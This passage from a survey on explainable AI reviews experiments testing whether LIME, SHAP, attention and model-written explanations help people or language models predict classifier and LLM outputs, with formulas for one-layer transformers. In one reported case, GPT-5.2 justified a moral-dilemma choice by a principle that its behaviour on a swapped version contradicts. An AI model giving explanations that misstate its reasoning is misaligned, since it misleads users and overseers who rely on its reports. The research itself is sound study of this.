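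### Why one list of weights works on new reviews

LIME gives a local explanation, which applies to one text. The linear student gives a global one, which applies to all of them. The student scores any review $x$ as

$$g(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

where $x_j$ records the presence of word $j$ in the review, and $w_j$ is the same in every review, like the SVM's coefficients in Lai and colleagues' study.

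If both models use the same unit, LIME's score for word $j$ in review $r$ can be split into two parts:

$$\beta_j^{(r)} = w_j + c_j^{(r)}$$

Here $c_j^{(r)}$ is everything specific to that review, including the effect of the surrounding words and the errors in LIME's approximation. Only $w_j$ carries over to other reviews, and a reader who sees a single score cannot tell how much of it is $w_j$. Suppose a word gets LIME scores of −0.08, +0.03 and −0.04 in three reviews. Its average effect is −0.03, but someone who saw only the second review would get the sign wrong. The linear student in effect averages over thousands of reviews, whereas a participant sees 20 reviews and most words only a few times.

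Unlike the list, LIME scores only the words already in a review, so it can suggest words to remove but not words to add. The list gave participants 20 words for each class, and they used it even when they could no longer see it. About 18% of their insertions in the test contained one of its words.

Two groups in the experiment allow a fairly direct comparison of local and global weights, since both saw highlights in the review and neither had the list. After adjustment, those who trained with the linear student's weights lowered BERT's confidence on test reviews by 7.9 points more than those who trained with LIME. Both groups were about the size of the control group, so the 95% confidence interval should run from about 2 to 14 points. The advantage may come from using the same weights for every review and have little to do with the linear student itself. Arora and colleagues did not test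 a list made by averaging LIME's scores over many reviews, which might also have worked.

The list helped people change BERT's output but not guess it. A participant can lower BERT's confidence by knowing only a few words that push in the right direction, but guessing the output requires weighing all the evidence in a review of well over a hundred words. The linear student matched BERT on 88.2% of the additional reviews, so its full set of weights contained much of the information needed to predict BERT. (These reviews all came from TripAdvisor. If BERT called most of them genuine, they were easier to match than a balanced set would have been.) But people could not add up the weights in their heads, and the list gave them only 40 of the weights.

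### LIME and SHAP on housing data

In a comparison of LIME with SHAP, local explanations also left people unsure about new cases. Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues tested 46 people with backgrounds in data science or machine learning (*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, 2023). Of these, 24 saw LIME and 22 saw SHAP, and no group went without explanations. A neural network had sorted Boston housing records into low, medium and high prices. The experimenters renamed the five features F1 to F5 so that participants could not rely on what they knew about crime rates or air pollution.

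Participants studied three records with explanations and then predicted the network's output on two new ones, both of which the network had misclassified. They got 20 of 48 predictions right with LIME (42%) and 15 of 44 with SHAP (34%). Guessing at random among the three classes would give 33%.

Participants then saw explanations of misclassified records and of counterfactual examples, and tried again. They got 31 of 48 right with LIME (65%) and 23 of 44 with SHAP (52%). On Jalali and colleagues' scoring system, LIME scored significantly higher in this second round (p = 0.029). But that system also gave credit for finding the true class. The numbers of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers did not differ significantly between the methods (p = 0.20). The second round used the same two test records as the first, so practice may again explain part of the improvement.

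After the first round, about three quarters of the participants said the explanations gave them too little information to judge a new record. Some who used LIME were confused because it gave different ranges for the same feature in records of the same class, much as a word's score can change from review to review.

### Checking whether an explanation contains the answer

When people fail to predict a model's output, either the explanation lacked the information they needed or they could not use it. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use simulated users to separate these possibilities. They train a neural network on the material a participant would see, including the explanation, and test whether it can learn to answer correctly. If the network fails even after many examples, people are unlikely to succeed. Its success shows that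 the information is there, but people may still be unable to use it.

The method worked best on a question about furniture prices. Crowdworkers saw an item's height, length and price, and had to say whether a model would predict a higher price if the item were longer. Each group of 20 workers was given a different explanation or none.

| Explanation | Simulated user, 1,000 examples (%) | People (%) |
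|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 |

LIME helped because its weight for length estimates how the predicted price changes as length increases, so the weight's sign answers the question. SHAP's sign instead shows whether the item's present length raises the prediction above the average.

For example, suppose that lengths are spread evenly from 7 to 17 and that length contributes $-(\text{length}-12)^2$ to the price. At lengths of 11.5 and 12.5 this contribution is −0.25, well above its average of −8.3, so SHAP gives length a score of about +8.1 in both cases. But the slope, which LIME tries to estimate, is +1 at 11.5 and −1 at 12.5, so making the item slightly longer raises the price at 11.5 and lowers it at 12.5. Chen and colleagues generated their prices from curves of this kind.

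People with LIME did significantly better than every other group but still scored 30 points below the simulated user. Their scores also varied widely, apparently because some worked out how to use the weights and others never did.

The simulated users are less convincing on forward simulation, because their task differed from the one Hase and Bansal gave people. Chen and colleagues used the same income data. After 1,000 examples, their simulated user predicted the model's output perfectly with LIME and 88.7% of the time without an explanation. They compare this with Hase and Bansal's participants, who were 81.9% accurate with LIME and 70.7% without. However, the simulated user saw an explanation of the record it had to predict, including the output of LIME's linear model. With LIME's weights alone, it scored 96.3%. Hase and Bansal's participants saw no explanations of the test records in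 forward simulation, and their accuracies in the comparison also include a counterfactual test.

Using a language model as the simulated user raises another difficulty, since it can bypass the explanation, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns.

### Tests with people since 2024

The clearest result for LIME on text since these experiments is negative. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) reports a forward simulation test in which people predicted an AI-text detector's output before and after seeing explanations from LIME, SHAP or Anchor. Their accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly, with SHAP and Anchor, and fell by 13.12% with LIME (p = 0.006).

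The same participants rated LIME the most useful of the three methods. They tended to agree that it helped them understand how the detector worked and would improve their performance in the second round. Hase and Bansal found no link between ratings and accuracy, but in this study the highest-rated method was the one that reduced accuracy.

Most tests with people in 2025 and 2026 studied explanations other than word scores. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, built a classifier that groups parts of a text into concepts and bases its output on them. On news articles, people correctly predicted its output 86.7% of the time with the concepts and 70.8% without an explanation. On beer reviews, the figures were 98.3% and 80.8%. People could see the concepts while guessing, so some of the gain may be leakage,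 as in Nguyen's study. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests the explanations that language models write for their own answers. Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026), in *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English*, used simulatability and what-if tests to evaluate three explainability techniques for text classifiers.

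*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested heatmaps of controlled accuracy on time series instead of text, but it suggests how accurate an attribution has to be before people can learn from it. Its 200 participants saw a heatmap with every test item. The heatmap marked the part of the curve that determined the class, but not whether that part was a peak or a valley. This prevented leakage, because participants had to learn the rule to get the answer.

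With fully correct heatmaps, participants predicted 69.0% of the outputs, compared with 50% for guessing. Average accuracy was 62.5% when the heatmap overlapped the right region by 85%, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. The difference in accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive, but at 70% and below nobody got more than three quarters of the answers right. Even with fully correct heatmaps, some participants stayed close to chance. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so those with flawed heatmaps couldn't reliably tell how little they had learned.

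## Predicting the answers of language models

Tests on language models have not shown that attention weights or post-hoc scores for single words help anyone predict a model's answers. In a 2023 benchmark, neither attention nor integrated gradients helped machine or human readers on average. In a 2026 study, naming the most influential sentence in a passage helped a machine reader, but naming the most influential word did not. Most of this research uses a second language model in place of a human reader, so how well its results apply to people depends on how well that model stands in for them.

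### Questions without a right answer

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) put yes-or-no questions to two small language models, Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion). The questions cover twelve topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking by AI systems. The task is to predict the probability that the model answers "yes" rather than "no".

The questions are deliberately matters of judgement. In one question, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single patient, and the model must say whether it would choose the single patient. A reader therefore gains no advantage from being good at finding true answers. Hase and Bansal, by contrast, had to balance right and wrong outputs to remove that advantage.

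Each question comes from a template with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap, so one template can produce 759,375 questions. In the doctor's dilemma, the phrases set the number of patients, who they are and what might follow from saving them. The benchmark uses 500 questions from each template for training and 50 for testing. The training questions use only some of the phrases. The test questions combine these in new ways and add phrases that never occur in training, so a reader cannot succeed just by averaging over familiar cases. Mills and colleagues started with several hundred templates per topic and kept the 15 whose answers a logistic regression predicted worst.

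The reader is GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. For each test question, it gets the ten most similar training questions from the same template, each with the explained model's probability of "yes" and an explanation. It then estimates that model's probability of "yes" for the test question, without an explanation for that question. Withholding this explanation rules out label leakage, as in Hase and Bansal's forward test.

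The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a predicted probability is from the actual one. If the model's probability of "yes" is $y$ and the prediction is $\tilde{y}$, the score is

$$y \log\frac{y}{\tilde{y}} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde{y}}$$

A perfect prediction scores 0. If the model's probability is 0.8, a prediction of 0.6 scores 0.09 and a prediction of 0.1 scores 1.36, so confident mistakes receive a heavy penalty.

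### No average gain from attention or integrated gradients

The table gives GPT-4's average score over the twelve topics. Lower is better.

| Explanations in the ten examples | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| The model's own written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |

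In every row, GPT-4's estimates were off by 12 to 15 percentage points on average. Attention and integrated gradients also did about equally well. In 24 comparisons, one per topic for each model, attention scored better in 11 and integrated gradients in seven, with six ties. Attention seemed to help on some topics and hurt on others. For Flan-Alpaca, it improved the score from 0.11 to 0.08 on questions about who was at fault in a personal quarrel, but worsened it from 0.19 to 0.22 on questions that invite flattery.

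GPT-4 probably did not receive most of the information in the scores. Mills and colleagues listed the 25 tokens with the largest absolute scores after the words "Pay attention to the following parts of the sentence". Like the highlights in Pruthi and colleagues' study, the list omits the size of every score and, for integrated gradients, the sign.

The tokens were often uninformative. One printed example includes "would", "choose", a question mark, fragments of "postpone" and the word "Answer". On average, only 27% of the words in a question come from the phrases that vary, and the rest are the same in every question from the template. A list of those fixed words cannot help a reader tell why the model answered "yes" to one version and "no" to another.

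Explanations can help on this test, since GPT-4 predicted much better with explanations written for an artificial linear model. The result is therefore evidence against short lists of tokens, but much weaker evidence against attention weights or integrated gradients shown more fully. The benchmark did not include LIME.

GPT-4 may also have predicted well enough without explanations to gain little from them. On three of the topics, Mills and colleagues tried the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as the reader. For Flan-Alpaca, its score (lower is better) was 0.18 without explanations, 0.17 with attention and 0.15 with integrated gradients. For Vicuna, it was 0.15 without explanations and 0.14 with either method. These gains are small and have no error estimates, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with explanations still predicted worse than GPT-4 without them.

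### The same questions with human readers

Mills and colleagues also paid ten people to do GPT-4's task for 40 hours each. The labellers had been to college and had to pass three practice questions in which the explanations clearly gave the rule. They saw the same ten examples as GPT-4 and were told to predict the model's answer, not give their own. They predicted only Flan-Alpaca's answers, on 1,848 prompts based on 375 questions from five topics.

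Across the five topics together, no kind of explanation clearly improved predictions, since the 95% confidence interval for each overlapped with the interval for no explanation. On hiring decisions alone, written reasons and lists of important tokens helped people, while GPT-4 did equally well without them.

Requiring intervals not to overlap is a demanding standard, because two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. With about 370 prompts for each kind of explanation, the results of the human test make a large overall benefit unlikely, but the test could have missed a modest one. It is the only test described so far in which people tried to predict a language model's answers from its attention weights, and it showed no sign that attention helps more or less than integrated gradients.

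### Naming the sentence a model relied on

A token list might fail because single tokens carry too little information. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth compared single words with whole sentences. They used MExGen, a post-hoc method that changes parts of a text and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. MExGen is related to SHAP but adapted to models that write free text instead of choosing a class.

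The three models to be explained were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each answered questions about Wikipedia passages, though some questions had no answer in the passage. Hong and Roth made 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. The reader, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to the first question and predicted that model's answer to the second, once without and once with an explanation of the first answer. Hong and Roth call this counterfactual simulation, although the second question is not an edited version of the first.

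They turned MExGen's scores into text with fixed templates, such as one stating that the model "mainly relies on" a quoted sentence. For comparison, they also collected justifications that the models wrote after answering and chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often GPT-5-mini predicted the exact answer.

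| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Sentence and word, rephrased by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

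The word scores had little chance of helping GPT-5-mini, which had already seen the answer. In the study's two printed examples, the most influential word is simply part of that answer ("Arthur" in "Arthur Woolf" and "pseudo" in "pseudo-sciences"), so it added no information.

Sun (2026), in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives another reason why scores for single words can be inadequate. A model that checks a claim against evidence may depend on the same name appearing in both, and separate scores for the two words do not show that they mattered together. Sun covers highlights, free-text explanations and chains of thought, and argues that no single form of explanation or measure of quality is enough for every task. The thesis includes a study with people, but it is about checking whether a model's verdict on a claim is right rather than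 predicting the verdict.

### Information about the passage or about the model

Much of the large gain from the most influential sentence may have nothing to do with the model. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini contain the two questions and the first answer but not the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gives GPT-5-mini part of a text it has not seen, and that text may contain the answer to the second question.

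One of their examples with a chain of thought shows how this can work. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. With the chain of thought, which mentioned that the passage describes only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The chain of thought provided information that anyone with the passage would already have had.

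Hong and Roth partly controlled for this by quoting random sentences from the passage. For Llama, random sentences raised exact matches by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most influential sentence, so MExGen's choice of sentence clearly mattered. But the sentence that answers the first question is more likely than a random one to be relevant to the second, especially because the dataset's unanswerable questions are written to resemble answerable ones. A stricter control would quote the sentence most relevant to the first question, chosen without access to the model.

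The rest of the table is hard to explain by information alone. Adding one word to the quoted sentence halved the gain for Llama, though the full sentence was still there. GPT-5-mini's predictions seem to have depended on the wording as well as the content. The choice of reader also mattered. When Hong and Roth repeated the test for Llama with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9, while the gain from chains of thought held up much better, at 17.9 points. When the readers saw the most influential sentence, their predictions of whether Llama would answer at all matched in only 40% of cases.

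In a further test, Hong and Roth followed the protocol of Pruthi and colleagues and trained a small Qwen model, the student, to imitate each of the three models' answers. Some students also learned to write the explanations. At test time, the student saw the passage and the new question but no explanation. Learning to write the most influential sentences changed exact matches by −1.0 points for Llama, 0.0 for Mistral and +0.2 for Qwen, so the large gain disappeared. Learning to write chains of thought still helped, by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

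This would be expected if the quoted sentence had mainly made up for the missing passage, since the student had the whole passage. It is not proof, because learning to produce an explanation also differs from reading one.

Hong and Roth left out attention because it has no standard implementation for models that write free answers and because its faithfulness is disputed, so their results don't show how attention compares with post-hoc scores. The results suggest that the unit of an explanation (a word or a sentence) can matter more than the exact scores behind it.

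### Explanations that models write themselves

Chains of thought gave the largest gains in this comparison, but much of their content is not specific to the model that produced them. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. The average gain was 19.6 points, about nine tenths of the 21.5-point gain when the reasoning came from the model being predicted. For each of the three models, its own reasoning was still the most useful, by 0.4 to 5.0 points.

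*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 18 more recent models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The researchers turned records from seven datasets into questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Each of the 7,000 test items paired one record with another that differed in at most two features. Five language models, acting as readers, saw a model's answer for the first record and predicted its answer for the second, with and without the model's written explanation.

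Because some models are easy to predict without any help, Mayne and colleagues report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a reader is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 points out of a possible 20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, which is 11% to 37% of the possible gain. The benefit ranged from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes records.

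Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% with the model's own explanations to 31.7% with those of other models. Again, roughly nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation. Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to models having some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks, and the result is consistent with that.

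Some explanations made prediction worse. For 6% to 15% of items, depending on the model, all five readers were wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but when the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

Any explanation that points to relevant facts can help a reader predict a sensible model's output, even if it doesn't reflect how the model computed it. To show that attention or LIME helps readers learn about a particular model, an experiment would need a similar control, such as scores computed from a different model with the same output. The comparisons of attention with LIME on text classifiers had no such control.

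### More confidence but little more accuracy

The readers in that research were all machines. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth gave a similar task to 28 students and two language models. The readers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. One starting question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the follow-up was whether they could if altered to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins.

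Explanations made the students much more confident that they could predict GPT-4's answers, but hardly any more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct answers out of 700 and could easily be chance. Some of the students' comments show how this happened. One student read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone away from a correct first guess.

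Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 15 for GPT-4.1, far more than for the students, but mostly because the language models attempted more items. The models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the students always had to choose. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1 attempted 77% of the items without explanations and 92% with them. Its accuracy over all items rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the items it attempted rose only from 86% to 88%, a gain about as small as the students'.

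The explanations in this study were sentences written by GPT-4, so the study offers no direct evidence about attention or LIME. It shows that a large gain for a machine reader can come from a scoring rule, so such a gain doesn't necessarily mean that the explanations would help people.

### How well a language model replaces a human reader

Mills and colleagues offer the most direct support for using language models as readers, since GPT-4 and the ten labellers led to the same overall conclusion, that none of the explanations helped. But the reasons may have differed. GPT-4 may have already learned what it needed from the ten examples, while people may have found the token lists unreadable. GPT-4 also predicted better than the labellers in almost every condition. Mills and colleagues infer that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit than to show a false one.

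Machine and human readers agree much less on individual items. In the study with 28 students, GPT-3.5-Turbo made the same yes-or-no prediction as the students about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. The stronger GPT-4.1 agreed with them 57% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. On follow-ups that reversed a premise of the first question, as with the altered Oscars, GPT-3.5-Turbo and the students agreed only 35% of the time without explanations and 30% with them.

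Language models can also ignore the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché and colleagues asked language models to predict text classifiers on tasks such as sentiment, news topics and professions. The models first saw examples of a classifier's outputs, in some conditions with LIME's word scores, and then predicted its outputs on new texts that came without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's tests, a model that always gave the true label would score only 50%.

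On several datasets, readers who knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%. They had seen none of the classifier's outputs, yet they must have reproduced at least 40% of its errors, presumably because the same texts mislead both. Pruthi and colleagues' crowdworkers also scored well above 50% on a balanced test, so people may have the same advantage. This advantage leaves less for an explanation to add and makes a high score poor evidence that the reader has learned about the classifier.

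LIME's scores significantly improved predictions when Qwen-3.5 was the reader, but the gain was small compared with the variation between experimental settings. Results were similar with Gemma-4 and Phi-4 but reversed with Llama-3.1. On IMDb film reviews, readers almost always gave the true label, whatever explanations they had seen. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier did not change this and generally lowered their scores.

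Poché and colleagues also examined a common remedy, which is to rename the classes "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on, so that readers have to work out what they mean. This creates a new form of label leakage. They invented an explanation that consists only of the real class name, such as "surgeon". With renamed classes, it beat every real method of the kind they compared it with, because readers could learn from it what "Class 1" stood for. A list of LIME's top words could have the same effect. If "Class 1" comes with "superb" and "moving", readers can tell that it means "positive" and then judge each new review by reading it.

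Using several language models makes the results depend less on any one of them, but the models' predictions are not independent. Qwen-3.5, Gemma-4 and Phi-4 made the same prediction about 85% of the time, so they could share a shortcut that people do not use.

Language models are still useful for ruling out explanations that contain no usable information, and for running thousands of comparisons before a human test. They are less suited to choosing between attention and LIME as displays for people. All of these experiments turned the scores into text, so they could not test how people read shades of blue, or red against green. No one seems to have given a language model both attention weights and LIME scores from the same classifier. A test with people need not be expensive. Mills and colleagues paid each of their ten labellers $320 for a working week, or about $3,200 in total.

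## What the two kinds of score say about a one-layer classifier

Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for attention, gradient and LIME scores in a one-layer transformer. The formulas show that the scores differ because gradient and LIME scores depend on both the attention weights and which way each word pushes the output, while attention weights alone leave out that direction. But even with signed scores, no list with one score per word can match a transformer on every text, because softmax makes each word's effect depend on the other words.

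### A classifier that adds up weights times values

The model has $K$ attention heads in its single layer, and a final linear layer turns their results for the CLS token into one number, $f$. The review counts as positive if $f$ is above zero and as negative otherwise. All the steps after the softmax are linear, so the output is a sum with one term per word and head:

$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t}\alpha_t^{(i)}u_t^{(i)}, \qquad u_t^{(i)} = W_\ell^{(i)}v_t^{(i)}$$

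Here $\alpha_t^{(i)}$ is head $i$'s attention weight on the word at position $t$, $v_t^{(i)}$ is that word's value vector, and $W_\ell^{(i)}$ is the row of learned numbers that the final layer applies to head $i$. Their product $u_t^{(i)}$, the word's signed value, is a single number that is positive if the word pushes the prediction towards "positive" and negative if it pushes the other way.

An attention display shows only the $\alpha_t^{(i)}$, usually averaged over heads, and leaves out the $u_t^{(i)}$.

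### How gradient scores use the attention weights

A gradient measures how much the output changes when a word's embedding changes slightly. The embedding, $e_t$, is the vector that represents the word and its position before the attention layer. With one head, the gradient is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top} + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\,(u_t - f)\,W_k^{\top}q$$

The matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ turn the embedding into the value and the key, $q$ is the CLS token's query, and $d$ is the number of entries in $q$. With several heads, the gradient is this expression averaged over them, with each head's output in place of $f$.

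The first term is the effect of changing the word's value while its attention weight stays fixed. The second is the effect of changing the weight. If the word's key matches the query better, the word gains weight and the other words lose weight. This raises the output only if the word's signed value is above the current average, $f$.

Both terms contain $\alpha_t$, so a word with almost no attention also has almost no gradient. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why some gradient scores correlate with attention, and they warn that the correlation may not hold in deeper models.

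The gradient is a vector, and researchers reduce it to one score per word in several ways. Taking its length removes the sign. Multiplying it by the embedding, a method called gradient × input, keeps the sign and in this model gives

$$\alpha_t u_t + \alpha_t(u_t - f)\,\frac{q\cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $k_t$ is the word's key. The first part is exactly the word's term in the output.

### The limit of LIME's scores

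LIME is harder to analyse because it alters many words at once. In this model, it replaces each deleted word with UNK, a special token for unknown words. Lopardo and colleagues derive the value that LIME's scores approach when the number of altered copies and the bandwidth are large. With one head, the score for a word that occurs once, at position $t$, is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t u_t - \alpha_{h,t}u_{h,t}\right)$$

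The first product is again the word's own term in the output. The second is the corresponding term for the replacement token, where $u_{h,t}$ is the signed value of UNK at position $t$ and $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the weight this position would get if every position contained UNK. With several heads, the score is the average over heads.

LIME compares a word with its replacement. If the final layer cancels a word's value, so that $u_t = 0$, the word's own term is zero however much attention the word gets. Lopardo and colleagues count this as an advantage of LIME over attention. But LIME can also give a word a score near zero because the replacement token, UNK, contributes about as much as the word does. A different replacement token could change the word's score, or even its sign, without changing the model's output on the original review.

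One remedy is to train the model to handle the replacement token. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) does this with a 760-parameter, one-layer, one-head transformer that adds or subtracts two integers. The model learns to treat a masked token as an unknown number and output the expected result, so removing a token has a definite meaning. Most text classifiers are not trained this way.

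The formula for LIME assumes that all words in the review are different, that no word dominates the attention, and that the review fills only a small share of the model's input window. UNK tokens fill the remaining positions.

The factor of 3/2 looks too large. When padding fills most of the window, replacing one word hardly changes the attention on the others, so the output is almost a sum of separate contributions from each word. A linear regression recovers such contributions exactly, which implies a factor of 1. The proof assumes that every number of deletions is equally likely given that word $t$ survives, but a word is more likely to survive when LIME deletes few words. The factor is the same for every word, so the mistake would not change the signs or the ranking.

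The distance between the formula's scores and LIME's actual scores averaged 0.81 across the test reviews, which Lopardo and colleagues call a very good match. For a review with 71 distinct words, like their example, that is a typical error of about 0.1 per word. The example filled 99 of the window's 256 positions, so deleting words would also have shifted attention to the remaining ones, which may have hidden the error in the factor.

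### "Questionable but popular film"

A four-word review with invented numbers shows how the scores differ. Suppose the model has one head and no CLS token or padding to take up attention. The output is −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8, so the model classifies the review as negative.

| Word | Attention weight | Signed value | Weight × value | Output without the word | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
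| Questionable | 0.4 | −3 | −1.2 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| but | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 | −0.09 |
| popular | 0.4 | +1 | +0.4 | −2.00 | −1.20 |
| film | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 | −0.09 |

"Questionable" and "popular" have equal attention weights, but deleting "questionable" makes the output positive, while deleting "popular" makes it more negative.

The term for "popular" is only 0.4, but deleting the word lowers the output by 1.2 because softmax makes the weights add up to 1. Without "popular", the other three weights grow from a total of 0.6 to 1. The weight on "questionable" rises from 0.4 to 0.67, and its term goes from −1.2 to −2.0. The output therefore falls by 0.4 because the "popular" term is gone, and by another 0.8 because the "questionable" term is more negative.

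In general, deleting a word from this model changes the output by

$$\frac{\alpha_t\,(f-u_t)}{1-\alpha_t}$$

The effect therefore depends on how far the word's value is from the output, which is the average of all the values. A word with a value of zero still has a small effect, because it pulls the average toward zero. Even a word with a large weight has no effect if its value equals the output. For example, if "popular" had a value of −2 instead of +1, the output would be −2.0 with or without it, even though the word gets 40% of the attention.

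A reader can predict the class after a word is removed by adding up the products of weight and value for the remaining words. Without "popular", the sum is −1.2 and the true output is −2.0. Without "questionable", the sum is +0.4 and the true output is +0.67. The size is wrong in both cases, but the sign, which determines the class, is always right in this model because renormalizing the weights only divides the sum by a positive number.

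The guarantee covers deletion but not replacement. If UNK replaces "popular" and takes over its weight of 0.4, the output is −1.2 when UNK has a value of zero. If UNK instead has a value of +1, as "popular" does, the output stays at −0.8 and "popular" seems not to matter. In tests that replace words, readers also need to know the new word's weight and value.

Measuring the effect of deleting each word separately doesn't solve the problem either. Deleting "questionable" raises the output by 1.47, and deleting "popular" lowers it by 1.20. Adding these changes to −0.8 gives −0.53 for a review without either word, but the true output is 0.

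### Why transformers are not additive

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues prove a general version of this point in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024). An additive model gives each word a score, which may depend on the word's position, and adds the scores to a constant. LIME fits an additive model, and people tend to read other attributions as if they came from one, expecting that removing a word with a score of 0.4 will lower the output by 0.4.

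The proof uses texts that repeat a single word, such as "perfect", "perfect perfect" and so on. In a text with $k$ copies, every copy has the same key, so each gets an attention weight of $1/k$. Every copy also has the same value vector $v$, so the attention layer produces

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{k}\,v = v$$

The result is the same for any number of copies, and so is the model's output. In an additive model, each extra "perfect" would change the output by that word's score. The two models can agree on all texts only if the output is constant or depends on the first word alone. With more layers, every copy still has the same vector after each layer, so the argument holds.

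The proof leaves out position embeddings, which real transformers use and would let a model tell the first "perfect" from the second. It also treats CLS as an ordinary token, but with a separate CLS token in front, the text no longer consists of identical tokens. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size still could not undo the softmax for every possible text, and they support this with experiments on unmodified models.

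The models were trained on artificial texts made from ten words with fixed scores, such as +1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", so the correct relationship was additive. A simple fully connected network learned this relationship fairly well, but the transformers' outputs hardly changed as "perfect" was repeated.

A four-layer BERT gave the following outputs, in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of "positive" divided by that of "negative".

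| Text | BERT's output |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

To fit the first two rows, an additive model has to give "perfect" a score of 0 in second position. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", the same as for "worst" alone. BERT instead behaved as if it were averaging the two words' scores.

LIME's scores can still be useful. LIME is meant to approximate the model only near one review, and a straight line can approximate a curve well over a short distance. The proof rules out an exact match across all texts, so readers have most reason to doubt the scores when using them to predict the effect of large edits.

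### SLALOM's two scores per word

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the additive model with SLALOM, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model. It gives each word $t_i$ a value $v(t_i)$ and an importance $s(t_i)$, and predicts the log odds as

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(t_i))}{\sum_j \exp(s(t_j))}$$

The value is the output for a text that contains only that word. The importance determines how much the word counts when others are present. The four-word review follows this formula exactly. Its values are −3, 0, +1 and 0, and its importances are 0.69 for "questionable" and "popular" and −0.69 for the other two words, which softmax turns into weights of 0.4 and 0.1. (Only differences between importances matter, so these are scaled to add up to zero.)

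SLALOM's weights need not match the attention weights in a real transformer, because SLALOM is a post-hoc method that estimates both scores from the model's outputs. If a model followed the formula exactly, querying it with each word alone would reveal the word's value, and querying it with pairs would reveal the importances. For example, "questionable" alone gives −3, "popular" alone gives +1, and the two together give −1. That is halfway between their values, so the two words must be equally important.

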